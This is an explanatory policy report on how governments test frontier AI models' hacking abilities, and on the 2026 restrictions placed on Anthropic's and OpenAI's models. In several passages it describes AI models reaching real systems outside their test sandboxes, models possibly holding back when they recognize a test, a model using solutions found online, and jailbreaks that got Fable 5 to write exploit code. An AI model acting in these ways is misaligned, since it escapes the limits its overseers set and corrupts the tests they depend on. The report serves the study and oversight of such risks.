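Officials need a rule for such cases. A rule that covers only models shown to be above 50% would exclude this one, because its true rate could be 46%, while a rule that covers every model not shown to be below 50% would include it. OpenAI took the second, more cautious approach with Astra, announcing that its preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The cautious rule suits early warning better, but it also covers more models that turn out to be less dangerous. The published order does not indicate which rule the agencies should use.

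More tasks would narrow the interval. With 60 successes in 100 tasks, it runs from about 50.2% to 69.1%, so its lower end is just above the threshold. But good tasks are expensive to build, and the number of simulated networks will always be small.

Running the same task again takes fewer resources, but it reveals less about how a model would perform on other tasks. NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact tasks in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider range of tasks they represent. The two can differ and require separate calculations, as the trade site ExecutiveGov noted. CAISI recommends statistical models that separate the effect of task difficulty from other variation in the results, and it demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, none of which was about hacking.

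This distinction affects how to read the standard errors in CAISI's table. The error for ExploitBench is 1.1 points, which looks small for a benchmark of 41 flaws in a single program. It is about what one would get by treating every flag as an independent result over three rounds of testing. The results are not independent, because a model that earns the hardest flag has usually earned most of the easier ones on the way. The true uncertainty about a model's ability to write exploits for other software is probably much larger.

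The same test can produce different scores for the same model. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. The joint assessment published 15 days later gave it 24%, perhaps because the testers had changed the setup. A gap this small would seldom matter unless the model was close to the threshold.

### How many attempts count

A low success rate can understate what an attacker could achieve by running a model repeatedly. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%.

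| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Over 99% |

A threshold is unclear unless the rule also states the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fall below a 50% threshold if testers counted the average result, but above it if they counted the best of ten. The average suits a user who needs the model to work every time, but an attacker who can fail many times cares more about whether it ever works.

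The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not be true. If a model scores 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, more attempts would not help. Testers can distinguish this from a 10% chance on every task only by running each task several times and recording its results separately. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as within a model's reach if at least two attempts succeeded, to exclude lucky successes. With a 10% chance per attempt, a model has a 26% chance of at least two successes in ten attempts, compared with 65% for at least one.

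Reports do not all use the same measure of success. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 22 narrow hacking tasks, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 20 of them "at least once". For a set of longer attacks, the report gives an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A high average success rate is harder to achieve than solving each task at least once, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

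### The UK's simulated networks

Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. When Claude Mythos Preview first completed it, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 11% to 60% for its success rate. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten, which gives an interval of 2% to 40%. These intervals overlap too much to tell from the success counts alone which model was better. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also includes progress made in unsuccessful attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17.

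A failed test can also be misleading. Mythos Preview at first could not complete Cooling Tower, another of UK AISI's simulated networks, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A later version of the model completed both networks.

By July 2026, four publicly released models had solved The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. UK AISI had already begun building harder networks. Its most difficult so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no way in planted by its designers. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of OpenAI's Astra models compromised the network in every completed run.

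The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automatic protection on its computers. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started with no passwords, on an attacker's machine connected to the network. Their only instruction was to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

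| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Headlines about a five-hour break-in referred to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Besides applying known techniques, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier networks.

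GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so the 95% interval for its success rate starts at about 76%. This is strong evidence about its performance on this one network. UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models are at its Critical level.

However, a misconfigured router made the test easier than its designers intended. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines on its edge. The result is therefore much better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The misconfiguration doesn't explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack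 a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports UK AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

In Irregular's tests on FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and it solved none in the "Elite" tier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the three lower tiers, so it did slightly better as the tasks supposedly got harder. There may have been too few tasks to show a difference, or the people who rated the tasks' difficulty may have misjudged which tasks are hard for a model. Officials should check such labels against results before basing a threshold on them.

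### Simulated networks and defended ones

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team. In a real company, staff who notice an intruder can cut off its access, and a failed attempt may therefore be the last. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success and each failure carries a 50% chance of ending the whole campaign. The chance of eventual success is then

0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

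even with unlimited attempts. Without defenders, it would approach 100%. Both numbers for the attack are invented, but they show why a score from an undefended network can't be converted into a risk for a defended one unless testers also measure how often the model gets caught.

Other differences also made Zero Energy easier than some real networks. Its designers had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. But the network may have been harder in other ways, because it had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines, which often give attackers a way in. It also had no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on, so the test does not show how the models would handle them.

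UK AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is right about their skill, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the result. But the models might do worse against a real company, where defenders could respond.

In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and NCSC (2026) describe weekly sessions that used frontier models defensively, to scan government code. They warn that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". Real code is larger and messier than a test task, and someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is genuine.

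### Leaks, saturation and models that recognize a test

A model can learn the answers to a public test in training or look them up during the test. When CAISI examined transcripts of models attempting Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task using a solution it found online, and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, had done the same. Cutting off internet access would have prevented this but would not remove answers from the training data.

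NIST has since started a separate program that tests models on data they can't have seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it will focus at first on models that interpret images. It will therefore not solve the problem for hacking tests soon.

A benchmark also stops being useful when the best models solve nearly everything in it, which testers call saturation. The best score on ExploitBench in CAISI's July table was 57%. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 100%. The test can still show that a weaker model is catching up, but it can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from anything better. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in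 months".

UK AISI measures the pace with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, and it would have roughly doubled in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. Zero Energy's designers expected it to last much longer than it did. A federal benchmark with a fixed set of tasks would face the same problem and need a steady supply of new tasks.

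A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. It might hold back, which would make its score too low, or attack more freely because the targets appear to be fake. Simulated networks contain many clues, such as invented company names and machines that nobody uses. Testers can read the transcripts for signs that a model has recognized the test, and compare its results on obviously artificial tasks with those on realistic ones. Neither check is conclusive, because a model that was holding back might also avoid mentioning that it had recognized the test.

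### What secrecy protects and what it costs

CAISI's private programming test, PortBench, shows why secret tasks are useful. In it, a model rewrites software in a different programming language. Based on standard benchmarks, the developer of GLM-5.2 rated its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, which is uncontaminated, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Leaked answers may not fully explain the gap, but without a private test CAISI would have had little way to check the developer's claim.

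Keeping the tasks secret requires control of the computers as well as the documents. In July, CAISI tested the American models through their developers' cloud services, so the tasks passed through machines the government did not control. That would be unacceptable for classified tasks, which may be one reason the federal framework reportedly calls for high-security storage.

Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't find its mistakes. Readers of CAISI's public reports, by contrast, can see that its standard errors look too small, or that GLM-5.2 received two different scores in a month. UK AISI disclosed its router mistake, so other experts can decide how much to discount the result. The classified benchmark probably has similar flaws, since competent testers regularly make such mistakes.

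Officials could keep the tasks secret and still disclose the kinds of ability the benchmark covers, the budget, the number of attempts and the rule for close cases. CAISI already publishes what PortBench measures and how models score, but not the tasks. A developer might tune a model to score just below the threshold, but only crudely without the tasks.

### Keeping the test inside the test environment

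Testing a model's hacking skill with its safeguards off is dangerous if the model can reach systems outside the test environment. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Some of the test environments were misconfigured. In most cases the models used basic methods, such as exposed passwords or keys, so even a model below a high capability threshold could do the same.

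Testers therefore need to block outside connections by default and have people try to break out of the environment before a model goes in. Working passwords should be out of the model's reach, and invented targets should not share names or addresses with real companies. Someone also has to watch the test and be able to stop it, which is expensive when a run lasts 40 hours. UK AISI kept the internet off during the Zero Energy runs. Even so, a router mistake remained after five months of careful design and gave the models unplanned access. It did no harm because it was inside the simulation, but a similar mistake at the boundary could have exposed real systems.

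Isolation makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can download tools and look things up. It is still the better choice for routine testing, and testers can put copies of common tools and documents in the sandbox. The NSA needs isolation more than most testers do, because a model that escaped into a classified network would be close to some of the government's most sensitive information.

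### What a cyber score leaves out

CAISI tests for some of the biological risks that the federal threshold leaves out. In its July report, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models. The test measured how readily a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it did not measure biological capability either.

The benchmark would also miss some cyber risks. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, which may matter more than what they do alone. The benchmark also doesn't measure the number of ordinary attacks. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, which it attributed largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing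 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, notes that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. A benchmark designed to identify the most capable models would probably not flag the cheap ones used in these attacks.

A capability score also does not show what a model will do when nobody has asked it to attack. The models that reached real systems in the summer had been told to carry out a test, and their hacking scores would not have predicted whether they would stay within the limits of that test. Measuring that requires a different kind of test, in which the model can exceed its instructions and the testers record whether it does.

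## When the government has held back a model

The Trump administration limited access to leading American AI models twice in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request. Neither case went through the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, because it was not due until 1 August.

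### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected Project Glasswing partners. The government had already seen both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, US officials, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

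The trouble began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

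Accounts of the next step conflict. David Sacks wrote on X that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. A person close to Anthropic said that officials asked the company in their first call to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* includes that denial and an unnamed senior official's complaint that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough. Several of the outlet's sources also said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order. If so, officials were holding Anthropic to the order a week after Trump signed it, before there were any terms for a company to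 meet.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license for any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, to use either model. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide. British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

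### How serious the jailbreak was

Sacks wrote that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. It later gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

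This comparison is more specific than anything the government has published, though Anthropic ran it itself. It also doesn't fully answer the worry. Fable 5's safeguards kept the general public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, so if attackers could widen a small gap in those safeguards, the gap could matter more than a weaker model giving the same answer.

Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote on 9 June that the team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it had a jailbreak that sometimes let the model carry out several malicious steps in a row. Davies called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a complete universal jailbreak, and nobody has shown otherwise.

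Anthropic's main objection was to the standard. It suspected that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, it argued, the same rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That seems right, and nobody had an agreed scale for telling a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic, Amazon and others have since begun drafting a scale with four criteria:

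- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to use;
- how easily someone could get hold of it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first. Officials presumably thought otherwise, but their reasoning is not public.

### How export controls reached a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS, which runs Commerce's export controls, can send one privately to tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation would need. Just Security noted that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

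BIS can also send such a letter without review by other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary BIS license applications. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said the government had made its own assessment of the risk, which he attributed to CAISI.

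The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that risk had some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

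A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet exports anything. Under the regulations, a company exports technology when it sends it abroad. "Releasing" technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, without receiving the weights or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

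Commerce's best answer is probably that access to a model gives away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival questions the model many thousands of times and trains its own model on the responses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a stretch. The rules on releases inside the country exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a release.

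The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another route, in which a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use equipment and software that the rules already cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he still thought the government's legal framework was plausible on its face, with the best case for controlling the weights themselves, which ordinary users never receive.

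Restricting access by nationality is also poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users this way, an American criminal could still have used the jailbreak, and some of the company's own foreign researchers could not have used the model to help fix it.

Four House members from both parties raised many of these problems with Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after that, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. A ruling would hardly help a company in Anthropic's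 position, because a lawsuit takes months and Anthropic had only hours to comply.

### The terms for lifting the controls

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, so for a few days some organizations could use Mythos 5 but nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5.

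Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic put the classifier's success rate at over 99%, though it also interrupted more harmless coding work. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

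- look for security risks and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), is a fair description. The promise about future models matters most here. Anthropic had voluntarily worked with government testers for nearly two years, but from July it did so under a written warning that the controls could return.

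### GPT-5.6 and the question of permission

The request to OpenAI came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The article called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model, in Axios' paraphrase of a source.

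That source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI's own tests put the flagship version, Sol, below the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not turn them into a complete working exploit on its own.

The preview began on 26 June. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI described the process more mildly in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), saying that it sent names and the government gave feedback. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that general release would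 follow on 9 July.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed permission. A source told Axios that the administration had given the wide launch a "green light". A White House official rejected the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI also said it had received a request, not an order, and that it had agreed because this was the strongest path to broader availability.

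Both accounts can be literally true. No law required OpenAI to wait, and no official is on record threatening it. But Altman had planned an open launch for 26 June and announced the limited one as "Bad news", in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. OpenAI accepted the restriction as its best path to a wide release, so it evidently thought that release depended partly on the government.

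Fear of being treated like Anthropic can't fully explain why OpenAI held back its model. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown, according to Axios' source. But withholding a model from paying customers is a bigger concession than showing it to officials, and OpenAI made that concession two weeks after Commerce took its main competitor's best models off the market.

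### The de facto licensing argument

De facto licensing means that developers in practice need the government's consent to release a model, though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress argued that the administration had created such a system through several steps, none of which would amount to licensing on its own. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser from the other side of politics, reached a similar view and called the regime "informal". The argument relies on four mechanisms.

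The mildest form of pressure is the expectation that companies will submit their models. Once the leading companies all do, one that doesn't will look as if it has something to hide. In September, Altman told Axios that review of OpenAI's next model had been voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

Procurement could turn the expectation into a rule. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) described three ways this could happen. Congress could write the review into federal purchasing law. The White House could add it to the rules that all agencies follow when they buy. Or a single agency could give bidders credit for the review at first and later require it. FedRAMP, the government's security authorization for cloud services, began as guidance from the president's budget office, became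 a practical necessity for selling to agencies, and was eventually written into law. Such conditions also reach companies with no federal contract, because contractors pass them on to their suppliers.

This route can be slow. Tillipman noted that contractors' objections narrowed a comparable Pentagon cybersecurity program and delayed it for years. This route also gives the government no leverage over a developer that neither wants federal business nor sells to federal contractors, although few frontier developers fit that description.

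Threatening to use other powers is quicker. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. This is the best evidence for the whole argument, because a senior official said on the record that companies that skipped the voluntary review might face compulsory controls.

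A later president might make the system mandatory, as Sacks reportedly warned Trump in May. Tillipman argued that federal risk frameworks tend to outlast the administrations that create them. The next president will also inherit a precedent for putting export controls on a model.

| Mechanism | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Yes: government testing before launch, and reportedly a "test case" for the order | Yes: OpenAI previewed the model and accepted a limited launch |
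| Procurement | No contract condition reported | No contract condition reported |
| Other powers | Used, through an export control letter | No explicit threat reported |
| A later president | Not tested | Not tested |

The White House's reply relies on the order's disclaimer. The official who spoke to Axios in July said the order bars any mandatory licensing. That overstates the clause, which limits only one section of the order and leaves agencies' other powers alone. Lutnick sent his letter ten days after Trump signed the order, and he did not need authorization from the order to send it. The disclaimer still has some value, because an agency that wants to block a release has to find a statute to rely on, and a developer can challenge the agency's reading of that statute in court.

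A better reply is that a settled process would replace arbitrary intervention. Both companies wanted one. OpenAI said it was accepting the limited preview while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process", and Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statute. Anthropic got a phone call with a 90-minute limit. With a named office, a written standard and a deadline, it might instead have received a finding it could answer.

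That is a strong case for having rules, but it supports this framework less well, because the framework is secret and has no pass mark. A company could cite little in it if an official asked the company to hold back a model. Kessler also said that companies that avoided the review could face export controls, which suggests that the government means to keep both the review and the controls. A compulsory scheme would at least have to state its terms, and an analysis in Just Security argued that the order's main flaw was its failure to make testing before release compulsory.

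The surest test of a licensing system is what happens to a developer that refuses. OpenAI agreed, so its case can't show whether it could have gone ahead anyway. Anthropic is said to have refused, but it denies this, and the government acted against a model that was already on sale because of a reported defect. That is closer to a product recall than to a license, even though the letter literally imposed a license requirement. The two cases show strong government pressure, backed in one of them by a legal power that no court has tested. They do not show that every frontier release needs government consent, and they are poor evidence of how the framework works because both predate it.

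### Releases from August to December

The clearest case since then is GPT-6 Astra. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model, and he called the review a "productive process". OpenAI launched it on 3 September, first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

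OpenAI attributed Astra's delay to its own safety work. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then held back parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards. Altman had quickly blamed the government for the limited launch in June, but he made no such complaint about Astra in the September interview. The review may have taken place during OpenAI's own delay without extending it.

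OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported this on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. By shelving the model altogether, OpenAI went further than the government, which had delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days and taken Fable 5 offline for 18. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

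Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* followed on 9 November, also for general use.

Outsiders can't tell from release dates alone whether federal review delayed any of these models. Developers seldom announce a date far in advance, so outsiders would learn that a review had pushed a launch back a week only if the company or an official told them. The June delays became public because Anthropic had to switch off a product people were using and Altman complained about the other delay. A company that now plans for a month of review from the start would have no unexpected delay to complain about, even if its model reached customers a month later than it could have.

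## How testing before release could cost a country its lead

If federal review delays the release of American models to customers by a month, the harm to the United States depends on how far ahead its developers are and what they can do while they wait. The usual measure of this advantage is the capability lead, the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. Both sides in the dispute want to keep the lead, but they disagree about how much testing before release shortens it and whether testing prevents something that would shorten it more.

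### The argument in its supporters' words

When Trump called off the signing of the executive order in May, he said he was protecting "a very substantial lead on AI", according to Mitchell (2026) in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

David Sacks gave the reasoning in a television interview the week after Trump signed the order. He said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", and he thought an "FDA for AI" could lose the race (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Sacks wrote on X that America was "tying itself in knots" with data center bans and a push for agencies to approve models in advance.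 He warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

Neil Chilson and the R Street Institute's Adam Thierer, another technology policy analyst, worry more about what officials would do with the process. In a response to the signed order, reproduced in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, Chilson objected that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving their views on its trusted partners. He argued that they could use those gaps to favor some companies, or let short-term security concerns outweigh long-term growth and innovation. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Thierer expected such open-ended orders to create "more avenues for public officials to exert control", including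 over models' output. By August he was telling Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

These points make a stronger argument together than separately. The lead is short, and Chinese developers will not wait. The official 30 days may also be only the minimum delay for American developers, since officials could take longer to decide that a model is covered and a later president could lengthen the review. Developers therefore have to plan for a delay that could be much longer than the one in the order.

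Most of these critics mainly object to compulsory approval, and several accept something milder. Sacks accepted the 30-day window, and Chilson thought the order might improve on the informal system it replaced. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order for keeping review voluntary but feared it could still become a gatekeeping system that slows innovation.

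### How a review could shorten the lead

The most direct drawback of testing is a later release, as even supporters of the May draft such as Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded. Opponents often compare AI review with much slower kinds of approval. Castro (2026) pointed out in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI developers often measure a development cycle in months. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, contrasted the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the lifespan of AI models, which "often come and go in just 10-15 months".

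Neither comparison fits a 30-day review. The drug figure also runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work before any regulator sees the drug. A more relevant argument comes from Aaron Poynton, an AI executive, who wrote in the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026) that even 90 days can be "a meaningful competitive gap" because rivals keep learning in the meantime. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a review could also delay access to new capabilities for companies that build on other developers' models.

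Reviews also take up staff and computing time. Engineers who prepare a model for government testers and answer their questions are not working on the next one. For a large developer, the loss is probably small. If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers lent 20 of them to a review for a month, it would lose 2% of that month's research, or a little over half a day. The loss would be larger if those 20 were its best security engineers, who would be hard to replace. A smaller developer would have to lend a larger share of its staff.

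Lost revenue could matter more. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that developers earn back much of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall (quoted in Willison, 2026). "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he wrote. A developer that earns less can buy fewer chips, which may delay its next model too.

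How much revenue a developer loses depends on which competitor ends that profitable period. If that competitor is another American company whose models also wait for review, review delays both launches and the period stays the same length. If it is a Chinese company seven months behind, a 30-day review cuts the period from seven months to six (14%), and a 90-day review cuts it to four (43%). Ball's argument is therefore strongest when the next competitor is foreign or an American company outside the scheme.

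Developers also learn from their users. In an article carried by Encode, an AI policy group, Chilson argued that testers can do only so much in a laboratory with a general-purpose technology that people will use in many settings. He was warning that approval would give "a false sense of security", but the point also applies to competition, because a developer doesn't learn what customers dislike about a model while it is in review. Trusted partners can give some of this feedback, but a few security teams will not use a model the way millions of people do.

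Investors may react more to uncertainty than to the length of the review. They can plan for a month's delay, but they can't easily estimate the chance that officials will keep a model from most of its customers. Ball also argued that the companies building AI data centers assume they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve 100 approved companies. Castro expected a compulsory system to make laboratories compete on their relations with regulators, which would discourage investment in frontier AI. Both arguments apply better to the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI than to a fixed 30-day window.

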